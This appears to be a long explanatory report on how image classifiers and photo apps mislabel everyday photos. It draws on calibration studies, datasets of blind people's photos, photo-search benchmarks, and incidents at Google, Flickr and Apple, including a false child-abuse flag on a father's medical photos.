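| Mammal, bird, fish, or reptile or amphibian | Kinds of animal | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Male or female face | People under 18 or over 59 | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| 20 everyday objects | Only the collection of photos | 0.2% | 0.5% |

On new breeds, about 5.3% of the most confident labels were wrong, 13 times the rate on familiar breeds. Even a 99% confidence threshold, which would be too strict for most apps, would let these errors through. When Li and Hoiem made the confidence scores less extreme, by an amount fitted to familiar photos, the error rate on new breeds fell to 2.2%, still higher than the scores implied.

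Li and Hoiem argue that training controls the network's output only where there are training photos, so its output for a new breed is partly accidental. This agrees with the mathematics of the loss, but their main experiments do not test it. The overlap of features that Pearce and colleagues described could produce the same errors if a new breed of dog has the features that distinguished cats from the dogs in the training photos.

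These rates are more informative about ordinary collections than those from ImageNet-A, because Li and Hoiem did not select photos that the network got wrong. Photos from a new source do not always cause overconfidence. On the everyday objects task, unlike the other three, the classifier was well calibrated on both sets of photos, although different research teams had collected them from Flickr at different times. In these tests, large increases came when whole breeds, species or age groups were missing from the training photos.

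### Newer networks

ResNet-18 is from the generation of networks that Guo and colleagues had found to be overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with more recent families and found that the newest, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. In older families, calibration worsened as networks grew and as photos differed more from the training set, but both effects were weaker in the newer families. Neither network size nor the amount of earlier training fully explained the difference, so Minderer and colleagues concluded that the network's design matters a great deal.

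More accurate networks are not necessarily more overconfident, but good calibration on known categories does not guarantee low confidence on unknown ones. On NINCO, the vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories wrongly accepted 69.5% of the photos as known categories, barely fewer than ResNet-50's 72.4%. The large improvement came from training on 21,000 categories first. More training data did not always help as much, since an EfficientNet also trained on 300 million other pictures still accepted 63.2%.

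### Can people predict the errors?

If people could tell which photos would confuse a classifier, they would know which labels to check. In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) ran five experiments to test whether people with no special knowledge of the subject could do this. They used natural photos that reliably fool classifiers, of the kind found in ImageNet-A. In the first experiment, participants could tell which photos machines would mislabel. In the next three, they could also predict the wrong label, so they were doing more than noticing that a photo looked odd. In the last, participants could still anticipate the errors when they saw the photos one at a time instead of in pairs.

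Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) are less optimistic about unaided judgement. Their earlier work found that people tend to assume a classifier reaches its decisions the way they do. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, participants caught more errors when they saw a map of the parts of the photo that had influenced the label, or examples chosen to explain it. The benefit of seeing both was not the sum of the two separate benefits.

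The two studies are compatible, because people can be good at judging which photos are hard and still trust a label too much when they see it. Both studies asked participants to look at photos with the classifier's behaviour in mind. But the owner of 20,000 photos mostly sees the ones a search returns, so they can't judge whether the photos the search missed were hard.

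## Studies of photos from homes and daily life

ObjectNet's photographers had to follow detailed instructions, but other studies use photos that people took more freely or for their own purposes. Most of these studies measure accuracy or search results instead of confidence, so they show how often systems fail on everyday photos but not how many of the errors would pass an app's confidence threshold. A study from Berkeley is an exception.

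### Four recognition systems and 1,208 home photos

For *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, Wang, Thai and Moore wanted photos that no recognition system could have seen before, so they asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to each take 15 pictures of objects in and around their homes. They had 1,208 photos after removing submissions that did not follow the instructions.

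The researchers ran the photos through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition, Google Vision and Facebook's Detectron2. Each system returned a list of labels with a confidence score for each. They also showed the photos to people, who named the objects they saw and reported how confident they were.

| Labels | Average confidence | Average accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, all labels | 46% | 44% | 2 points |
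| People, all labels | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| Systems, confidence of 80% or more | 90% | 63% | 27 points |
| People, confidence of 80% or more | 94% | 70% | 24 points |

Across all labels, the systems look almost perfectly calibrated, but they listed many labels with low confidence, while people named only the objects they thought most likely to be present. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the high-confidence labels, and the systems' small advantage in calibration disappeared.

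The 2-point average doesn't show the 27-point difference among labels with a confidence of 80% or more, as in the invented example of 10,000 photos with a low calibration error. If those labels made up more than about 7% of the systems' total, the rest must have been underconfident on average for the overall difference to be only 2 points.

Wang and colleagues recruited a separate group of judges to estimate what percentage of other people would report that the labelled thing was in the photo, and paid them according to these estimates. The 63% is the average estimate, not the share of labels that were correct. It could mean that everybody would accept 63 labels out of 100 and nobody would accept the other 37, or that about two thirds of people would accept each label. Only in the first case would 37% of the high-confidence labels be plainly wrong.

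Labels such as "indoor" make the figure harder to interpret. For one photo, people answered "remote" with 85% confidence and "buttons" with 52%. Google Vision's labels with similar confidence were "indoor" at 87% and "font" at 75%. "Indoor" may well be true, but few people would think of it when asked what was in the photo. If the judges gave it a low score for that reason, the system would appear overconfident about a correct label.

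The human results suggest that the scoring method strongly affects measured accuracy. When people were 94% confident on average, the judges estimated their accuracy at only 70%. Some people may have misidentified what they saw, but they seem unlikely to have got 30% of such household objects wrong. They may have used a word that others would not choose, or named a detail that others would overlook. If the scoring understated the systems' accuracy by a similar amount, the systems were overconfident by much less than 27 points. But a judge who sees only the photo may accept a plausible wrong label, which would make the systems look more accurate than they were.

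The report is an undated blog post that cites no paper and gives no test date or software versions, so readers can't tell how well the results apply to current versions of these products. It also averages the four systems together, although a score of 90% from one may not mean the same as 90% from another. One badly calibrated system could account for much of the difference. The study is still useful evidence that people did not always agree with labels that these systems scored highly, but it does not establish how often the labels were wrong.

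### Photos taken by blind people

In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 ImageNet classifiers on photos that blind people had taken with their phones to find out what was in front of them. Their VizWiz-Classification dataset has 8,900 photos in 200 of ImageNet's categories, including remote controls, pill bottles and table lamps. The blur and bad framing in its photos occurred when people took them, whereas the flaws in ImageNet-C's pictures were added digitally.

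The researchers started with 39,189 photos, each with five captions written by other people. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories and dropped names that were ambiguous or required expert knowledge, including breeds of dogs and cats. They kept a photo if one of the remaining names appeared in at least two of its captions, which left 15,567 photos. Three crowd workers then marked the categories they could see in each photo, and the researchers kept the categories that at least two workers marked. Finally, they removed categories with fewer than four photos.

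This process removed 77% of the original photos. Some of these may have shown an ImageNet object that the captions described in other words, but others showed nothing on the list, and a photo app would still have to handle those. The accuracy figures therefore apply to photos for which the label set had a correct answer, and are little help in predicting how a classifier would handle unknown categories.

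Bafghi and Gurari counted an answer as correct if it matched any category in the photo, and 36% of the photos had more than one. Even so, the best network, VOLO, was 57.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% on ImageNet. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 42.9%. The average drop was about 36 percentage points. The results are not perfectly comparable, because the ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 of its categories and the figures for these photos cover only 200.

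Accuracy was still 31.6 points lower than on ImageNet when the researchers counted only the photos they classed as clean, so poor photography was not the main reason for the drop. They also measured more variation among photos of the same category than in ImageNet, which may explain part of the remaining difference. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher than on ObjectNet.

People had already checked most of the photos for flaws, and the researchers labeled a photo with a flaw if at least two of five people had noticed it. The table compares the photos with each flaw to the clean photos.

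| Photos | Number | Average drop from clean photos | VOLO's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,949 | – | 59.7% |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points | 55.4% |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 points | 56.9% |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 points | 54.7% |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points | 53.1% |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 points | 49.6% |
| Obscured | 169 | 17.5 points | 40.8% |

The groups of dark, bright and obscured photos are small, so Bafghi and Gurari warn against drawing firm conclusions from them. The groups also overlap, because a blurred photo may also be rotated. Two people could call a photo clean while two others called it blurred, and at least 1,995 photos count as both clean and flawed. The true effect of some flaws may therefore be larger than the table shows.

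People can easily correct rotation, but it reduced the networks' accuracy more than twice as much as blur did. An owner who photographs a medicine packet lying sideways on a table may not think of the photo as difficult.

Accuracy on digitally damaged pictures did not predict accuracy on the real flawed photos well. Across the networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet-C's blurred pictures was associated with only 0.42 points more on the real blurred photos. A version of ResNet-50 trained on altered pictures to make it more robust scored 56.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.6% for the ordinary version. On the real flawed photos it scored 34.1%, three points below the ordinary version. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that such training fits the networks too closely to artificial damage. Networks trained on larger collections did somewhat better on the new photos than expected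 from their ImageNet scores.

The mix of objects in the collection is also uneven, as one would expect in a home. Ten of its 200 categories appear in 5,005 of the photos, while 100 rare categories appear in 896. The researchers found that networks were more accurate on the ten most frequent categories than on the others. A single accuracy figure for a household's photos could therefore depend heavily on a few common objects, and searches for rarer ones could do worse.

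These photographers could not look at the screen and retake a bad shot. Sighted people probably keep fewer photos with an object half out of the frame, so classifiers may be more accurate on their collections than the overall accuracy suggests.

### Objects that are rare on the web

Training on web pictures with captions had greatly improved CLIP's results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP also worked well on blind people's photos. They compared 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of these photos, VizWiz-Classification and ORBIT, and two collections of web pictures, MS-COCO and Open Images.

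The researchers used the same number of possible names for every collection, because a test with 200 names is harder than one with 80. They repeatedly drew a random set of categories, drew an equal number of photos from each, and had the model choose the name most similar to each photo. Accuracy was on average 15 points lower on blind people's photos, and the difference ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points across versions.

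For the ORBIT dataset, 67 blind or low-vision people used their phones to film 486 objects, both in isolation and among other things. Some were unusual objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes, Braille note-takers and devices that beep when a cup is full. VizWiz-Classification has none of these aids among its 200 categories because the categories come from ImageNet.

Massiceti and colleagues gave the models 20 names at a time. One was the correct name, and the other 19 belonged to ordinary objects. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

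| Object | Filmed alone | Filmed among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Objects that assist blind people | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Objects that only blind people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

The correct name was always on the list, so these are errors on known categories. When a model misidentified a Braille note-taker, its answer had to be the name of some ordinary object, which the owner might find plausible. Clutter made the difference larger, perhaps because other objects in the picture matched some of the wrong names.

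To look for a cause, Massiceti and colleagues counted how often the objects' names appeared in the captions of three large training collections, the biggest with 2.3 billion captions. Adjusted for the number of synonyms searched, names of assistive objects appeared about 16 to 17 times less often than names of ordinary objects. Versions of CLIP trained on more pictures were usually more accurate on both kinds of object, but the gap in accuracy stayed about the same. Collecting more web pictures may add many pictures of ordinary objects, such as mugs, without adding enough of assistive objects, such as Braille note-takers.

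The count is consistent with rarity causing the errors but does not prove it, since assistive devices might also be harder to recognise by sight. The same problem could affect other things that people own but seldom post online, such as old hand tools or medical equipment. Massiceti and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models of this kind are biased by geographic location, so a household's country may affect which of its belongings the models recognise.

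The models were also 7 points less accurate when a name described an object's material ("plastic") than when it described its colour ("yellow"). A person who searches for an object by how it feels may therefore get worse results than one who searches by how it looks. In some tests, giving the models five example pictures of an object reduced the difference in accuracy between assistive and ordinary objects.

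### Specific but wrong product names

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether multimodal language models, which have no fixed label set, could name household products in blind people's photos. They chose 1,859 photos from the VizWiz collections. Of these, 729 had no flaws. The other 1,130 had flaws such as blur, but people had still described them. The researchers recorded each photo's product, brand and variety, and dropped photos whose product they could not identify.

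They gave the photos to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, and checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it matched all the recorded details, allowing for minor differences in spelling or wording.

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
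| Blurred only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Badly framed only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotated only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| More than one flaw | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The models could usually name the products in photos without flaws. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.5% on those photos to 74.9% on the flawed ones, even though people could still tell what most of the flawed photos showed. Small differences between photos could also change the answer. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photo that cut off half of the "M". Three of them named it correctly in another blurred, sideways photo that showed the whole letter.

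Many of the wrong answers were very specific. For a blurred can of Great Value kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup from Dole, and Molmo described turkey chili from a brand called Honeysuckle Hill. When part of the name was missing from a pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. Molmo described a yellow tea capsule as a box of Land O'Lakes butter and gave the company's postal address. None of these descriptions expressed doubt or came with a confidence score that an app could compare with a threshold.

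The instructions may have encouraged this. Garg, Tang and colleagues told the models to identify the brand and variety and to avoid vague language, because blind people had asked for such details in a survey. A model allowed to answer "a can, but I can't read the label" might have invented fewer brands. The experiment did not compare the two kinds of instruction, so it cannot show how much the instructions mattered.

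Because the scoring is strict, the error rates also overstate how often ordinary photo search would fail. Llama identified a box of "Chewy Lemonhead & Friends" as lemon candy from Lemon Head, which counted as wrong because it left out part of the brand and the word "chewy". A search for "candy" would still find the photo. But if the can of beans were labeled as strawberries, a search for beans would miss it and a search for fruit would return it.

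In the survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States, about three quarters used AI tools to identify products at least once a week. They reported missing information as the most frequent problem and completely invented descriptions as the least frequent. One participant's tool had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. Others said their tools had described green beans as spark plugs and a pregnancy test as a pen.

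People can report only the errors they notice, and more than half of the participants said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product description. In an earlier experiment cited by the researchers, blind participants noticed only about half of a food recogniser's mistakes, even after several attempts. Sighted owners could more easily spot a can of beans labelled "strawberries", but only by looking at the photo and label together.

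The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may read blurred packaging better. Each photo shows a single packaged product, usually with text on it, and the researchers excluded books, clothing and unpackaged electronic devices because the correct answers were hard to verify. The figures don't measure how well these models name pets, furniture or places.

### Searching three real albums

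Photo owners usually encounter labels when they search. *PhotoBench* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a test built from three people's complete albums, which the researchers bought with the owners' consent. They removed or masked private material but kept the blurred shots and near-duplicates that a curated collection would leave out. The test has 3,582 photos from 2018 to 2025, most with their original times and locations.

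The test has 1,188 searches in Chinese and English, some of which deliberately have no matching photo. A language model, not the photos' owners, wrote the searches from information about the photos, such as the visible objects, the place, the people and the likely reason for taking the picture. The searches with no match are meant to resemble those of a person who misremembers an event. The model made them by changing a detail of a plausible search, for example by adding a year in which the owner had not visited a place. Human experts then confirmed that no photo matched.

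The researchers tested the built-in photo search on six phones (Phone A to Phone F). They reset each phone, copied the albums onto it and gave it 24 hours to index them. They also tested nine agents, language models that can call other software. The agents could search by visual similarity, filter by time and place, search by face, and combine the results.

The table shows some of the results. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

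| System | F1 when a match exists | Returned nothing when no match exists | Empty results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 12.4% |
| Phone C | 34.4% | 48.8% | 20.1% |
| Phone E | 38.3% | 82.3% | 20.9% |
| Phone F | 40.2% | 63.4% | 36.5% |
| Agent with OpenAI o3 | 48.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 13.3% | 18.2% |
| Agent with Qwen3-235B | 51.9% | 6.7% | 14.3% |

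When no photo matched, the phones returned nothing 49% to 82% of the time, while the agents did so 7% to 35% of the time. The agent with Qwen3-235B had the highest F1 of the nine on searches with a match, but it returned photos for about 93% of the searches without one.

A search engine that often returns nothing will also tend to return nothing when no photo matches, so the phones' results look less impressive once we count their wrong empty results. For every time Phone B correctly returned nothing, it returned nothing about seven times when the album held a matching photo. The published percentages for the agents fit a total of 120 searches without a match, about a tenth of the test. If that is right, about 10% of the empty results from a system that returned them at random would be correct, and Phone B's 12.4% is barely better.

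Xu and colleagues attribute the phones' empty results to cautious design, but their scoring counts every empty result as a rejection, so it cannot distinguish caution from failure. On searches that depended only on recognising a person, the phones' F1 was between 0% and 10.3%. The published test procedure has no step for telling the phones who the people were, whereas experts labelled the faces for the agents with roles such as "spouse". A phone without any names would return nothing for a named person, whether or not that person was in the album.

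The researchers' own search system did better on both parts of the test. It had an F1 of 63.3% when a match existed and returned nothing for 53.3% of the searches without a match. When it returned nothing, it was right 50.8% of the time. The system applies simple rules first and uses a language model to plan the search only when the request is complicated. It needs checking on other albums because the researchers, several of whom work for the phone manufacturer OPPO, developed it alongside the test.

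These figures don't measure how often labels are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the owner searches for "Sunset photos at the beach last summer", but the album has no such photo. A system that matches photos to the search by visual similarity returns sunsets in other places and beach photos from other years. Labeling each of those photos "sunset" or "beach" would be correct. The error is in the retrieval, because the system ignored part of the request or had no rule for rejecting a partial match.

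If an app labels a dog "sheep", a search by date and place may still return the photo correctly, because a labelling error affects only the searches that use the label. A retrieval error can occur even when every label in the album is right. An owner who complains about a wrong result in a commercial photo app usually can't tell which kind of error caused it.

Searches that depend only on what is visible, such as "cat under the car", come closest to a test of labels. On these searches, the phones had F1 scores between 20.5% and 40.6%, and the best agent scored 37.6%. A low score can mean that the system missed matching photos, returned too many others, or misunderstood the query. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need the labels or similarity scores that each system assigned to a photo before the search, which the phones' search screens do not provide in this test.

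## What has gone wrong in photo services

People who complain publicly about a photo app usually describe what appeared on the screen, which can have several causes. The app may have applied a wrong label, made a retrieval error, or mixed up two people during face grouping, which gathers photos of similar faces so that the owner can name the person. In some cases the software worked as its makers intended, and a rule or an employee's decision caused the trouble. Reports of the best-known cases include enough detail to tell most of these causes apart, but none gives the confidence score behind the wrong label.

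### Google Photos in 2015

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in Brooklyn, found that it had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas" (CBS News, *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*). The word has long been used as a racist insult. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. In a second post, reproduced in HuffPost's *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As ‘Gorillas'* (2015), he added that the app did this only with photos that included his friend.

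Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within about two hours and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, Google resolved the problem within 14 hours.

Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* suggested that facial recognition was to blame. The evidence points to object labelling instead, because the app supplied the category "Gorillas", whereas owners name face groups themselves. Google's apology, in The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), also referred to image labelling.

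Zunger said at the time that such problems can arise from obscured faces and from the different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting. Two former Google employees gave a fuller explanation in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They said that the training collection held too few photos of Black people, and that nobody noticed the fault before release because Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature. Their account fits Li and Hoiem's experiment on faces, in which confident errors became much more common for age groups missing from the training photos. But it is the recollection of two unnamed people, and outsiders cannot check it without the training data.

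The same app also made many harmless mistakes. It labelled dogs as horses, clocks as hubcaps, and a friend's bloody elbow as "food", according to a press report reproduced in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015).

### The repair, and two tests of it

Google announced that its Photos app would no longer label groups of photos "gorilla". PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* quotes Google's promise of longer-term work on words that need care in photos of people and on recognizing dark-skinned faces.

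In January 2018 WIRED published a test of Google Photos on more than 40,000 pictures of animals. The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) reports WIRED's conclusion that Google had stopped Photos from labelling anything a gorilla, chimpanzee or monkey, even pictures of those animals.

The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023, comparing four companies' apps on 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects.

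| App | Search for gorillas | Searches for other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most of them, but no baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Only photos containing the written word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape | Found them, except for most primates |
| Amazon Photos | Gorillas mixed with other primates | Also returned too much |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing |

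Google and Apple found lemurs but missed every ape and monkey. A classifier that was merely bad at primates would be unlikely to do this, so the pattern suggests a deliberate rule. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had blocked the labels because it had decided that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, so its block remains an inference. OneDrive's empty result is not evidence of a block, because OneDrive failed on every animal the reporters tried.

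Forty-four images are far too few to estimate how often an app mislabels a photo, but a handful of searches can reveal an all-or-nothing rule. The reporters also tried Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture. Lens suggested a breed for a dog, but for a gorilla it returned only similar-looking pictures, without a name. Those pictures showed other gorillas, so the software could evidently match the animal even though it withheld the name.

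In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone owner reports that a search for "monkey" found nothing, while a search for "animals" brought up all the animals, including monkeys.

### Does the block remain?

The most recent dated test of Google's block appears to be the Times's, from May 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* claims that the fix was still in place "nearly a decade later", but the page has no date and reports no test. In June 2026, ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reported a complaint that the app's newer search, Ask Photos, could not find a monkey at the zoo. The old block might be the cause, but this might equally be one of the many failures that users were reporting for other subjects that month.

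There is better evidence that Google Photos still refuses some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user whose searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing in either Ask Photos or classic search. Searching for "hemp" brought up the expected pictures, so the app had indexed them, and the refusal concerned the search word, not the photo's label. Android Authority suspects the safety filters of Gemini, Google's language model, but notes that they would not explain the failure of classic search. Google had not yet replied to its questions.

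The state of the primate block in late 2026 is therefore uncertain. An owner with pictures of both lemurs and gorillas could learn a good deal about it by searching for each animal in both classic search and Ask Photos.

### What removing a label does

A developer can remove a label at two points, and the choice matters. Suppose a dog in a field gets logits of 7 for "sheep", 6 for "goat" and 4 for "dog", and the app's threshold is 50%.

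| | Sheep | Goat | Dog | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels available | 71% | 26% | 4% | sheep |
| "Sheep" hidden after softmax | hidden | 26% | 4% | no label |
| "Sheep" deleted before softmax | deleted | 88% | 12% | goat |

Hiding the label after softmax leaves the photo without a label. If the label is deleted beforehand, softmax redistributes its probability among the remaining labels, and the classifier labels the dog a goat with 88% confidence. It isn't clear from the public accounts which method Google used. Google withdrew "chimpanzee" and "monkey" along with "gorilla", which at least kept the classifier from applying the most similar labels instead.

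Either way, the classifier is no better than before. The app can no longer apply the offensive label to a person, but it also can't find gorillas, no matter how well the network has learned to recognise them. A zookeeper or a traveller back from Uganda who searches their photos for gorillas will get no results.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the Times that she had favoured removing the label, "at least for a while". She weighed how rarely anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype. The size of the service strengthens her argument. When Google announced *Ask Photos* in 2024, it said that users uploaded more than 6 billion photos a day, so one such mistake per billion photos would mean about six a day.

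The argument is weaker as a reason to leave the label out indefinitely. Google told the Times that it had improved its technology and diversified its image collections, but users cannot check whether the improvement worked while the label is missing. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google's and Apple's software could by then tell primates from people, and that the companies were leaving the label out to avoid risking their reputations. He also asked how people could trust the software in other situations if the companies did not solve this problem.

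The error came back in another Google product. A person familiar with the matter told the Times that, years after the Photos incident, a Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. The testing allowed Google to fix the fault before customers had the feature. Removing a word from Photos could not have prevented the camera's error.

Google has also used a milder fix. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an article by Kayser-Bril of the German research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that in 2020 Google's labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun". With a light-coloured overlay on the hand, the label was "tool". Google apologised and now shows "gun" only when the confidence score is very high. Users can still find photos of real guns under this stricter threshold, but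 it doesn't stop errors that already have very high scores.

### Flickr's tags, and why "animal" was no safer

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, had a similar failure a month before Google. In May 2015 it began automatically tagging users' photos so that searches would find more of them. The system correctly tagged a black-and-white photo of London's Tower Bridge with "architecture", "outdoor", "city", "monochrome" and "skyline" (CNNMoney, 2015). But it also put "ape" and "animal" on a portrait of a Black man, and "sport" and "jungle gym" on photos of concentration camps. The Independent's *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes* reports that one of these photos showed a gate at Dachau.

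These were object-labelling errors, not search or face-grouping errors, because the wrong words were on the photos themselves. "Jungle gym" is a plausible mistake if the classifier responded to metal bars, much as a white circle led Warden's phone to label a plate "Toilet seat", but nobody outside Flickr could test that. Imaging Resource's *Flickr faces backlash after new system tags concentration camps ‘jungle gyms’* (2015) shows that the system also tagged a photo of a white woman "ape", so the error did not require dark skin, though it may still have been more common for some people than for others. The Independent adds that most of the automatic tags were correct.

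Flickr acknowledged the errors and said that its software would learn as users added and deleted tags. It also seems to have removed "ape" from its tagging vocabulary, as Imaging Resource observed. But PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* (2015) found that the man's portrait was still tagged "animal" after the "ape" tag had gone.

A broader label can be just as insulting as a narrower one, which matters for any developer who would rather fall back on a broader label than lose a category. Kayser-Bril investigated an iPhone that had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". The picture at issue showed cartoon characters, and AlgorithmWatch made a slightly modified version of it. Apple labelled both versions "People", but only the characters with darker skin also got "Animals". Google Vision, an online labelling service, did much the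 same with "Mammal". When AlgorithmWatch tried other cartoon characters in Google Vision, adding a dark overlay to the skin changed the label from human to animal in most cases.

Comparing two versions of one picture gives stronger evidence about skin colour than a collection of complaints, because little else differs. But the pictures were cartoons, and the article doesn't give the number the group tried. A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch said her phone had also labelled her children "Animal". Kayser-Bril's list of possible causes includes unbalanced training photos, racist labelling by the people who tagged them, and models that engineers had not optimised for fairness. He concludes that only an independent audit could identify the right one.

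### A grandmother in a search for "dog"

In 2025, the photographer William Damien searched his iPhone for "dog", as he often did to find pictures of his wife's late pet. The results included a portrait of his late grandmother Anna, a Black woman. He describes the search in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos*.

The most likely cause of the result is a stored "dog" label. By iOS 16, Apple's photo search matched words against a fixed list of tags, and if it still did so in 2025, the classifier must have given the portrait that tag. If Apple had moved to comparing each photo directly with the search word, the system must have rated the portrait as too similar to "dog". Either way, the system misjudged the image, and the search screen can't show which method it used. Face grouping can't explain the result, because Damien searched for a kind of animal, not a name.

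In the black-and-white portrait, Anna lies with her eyes closed and a hand against her forehead, wearing a white headscarf. Damien had edited the picture to deepen the contrast between her skin and her white clothes, and he suspects that this confused the classifier. She appears many times in his library and only this image came up, which is consistent with his suspicion. The unusual pose, half-covered face and strong contrast are all changed conditions, so any of them could have contributed. Damien also suspects that such errors are especially common with pictures of Black people. One photo is not enough evidence for that, but AlgorithmWatch's altered pictures make it a reasonable concern.

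Damien asked Apple for a way to report the error. His iPhone had no control for marking a search result as wrong, so the portrait would come up in every search for "dog" unless he deleted it. Google's Ask Photos has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for its responses, but Google describes them as a way to send feedback and does not promise that they will remove a wrong match.

### Apple's album titles

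In June 2026, complaints about the titles that Apple's Photos app gives albums spread on Chinese social media. They appear in *苹果相册“人工智障”式取名登热搜* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nobody has verified the examples, and the article includes no comment from Apple.

Most of these errors are in titles rather than labels. The app reportedly titled photos taken at home a travel diary, a group photo of four roommates a joyful reunion, and a graduation picture of two roommates "Big day". That last title fits a graduation, but the owner took it to mean a wedding. To write such titles, software has to guess what an occasion meant to the people there, and it can guess wrongly even if it has recognised every person and object correctly. Titles can also draw on information from outside the picture. Dataconomy describes a feature that names a collection after the concert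 or sports match its owner attended.

One complaint does resemble the errors in earlier sections. An owner photographed a pair of patterned pyjama trousers, and the app filed the picture under "dog". If the report is accurate, the app gave the trousers the wrong object label, perhaps because the pattern looked like fur. Two other complaints concern tone. The app supposedly titled one album "Old man dog" and another "Big fat cat". It identified the animals correctly, and only the descriptions annoyed or amused people.

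### A medical photo and a closed account

The most serious case involves a different kind of classifier, one that searches for child sexual abuse material. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes a San Francisco father, whom it calls Mark, who photographed his son's swollen groin in February 2021 to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had backed the photos up to Google, which disabled his account two days after he took them.

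Google and other companies detect known abuse images by comparing a digital code for each photo with a database of codes. Mark's photos were new, so that method could not have matched them. A classifier flagged them instead, which Google had developed by 2018 to recognise images nobody had reported before. Google had trained it on potentially illegal images from users' accounts and on innocent ones, so that it would not flag babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers.

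Before Google locks an account over a flagged photo, a human moderator confirms that the photo meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google then searches the account for more such material and reports the user to a national clearinghouse in the United States, which can alert the police. In Mark's case, the reviewers also objected to a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to the video, but thought it sounded like a family morning he might have filmed.

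The San Francisco police obtained everything in the account and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report with a second appeal, which Google also rejected. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, and his Google-supplied phone number. A father in Houston had the same experience within a day of Mark's, after a paediatrician asked for photos. The police cleared him too, but Google kept his account closed.

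The Times reporter saw Mark's photos and called the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit. They were innocent because of his reason for taking them, which no classifier can read from the pixels. A classifier could therefore be accurate about what a photo shows and still lead to a false accusation. Human review was supposed to prevent this, but the reviewers were judging the same picture. Google said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that it had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would recognise medical conditions. The appeals were a better chance to correct the mistake, since by then the company had the father's explanation and, on the second occasion, the police's conclusion, but Google stood by its decisions in both cases.

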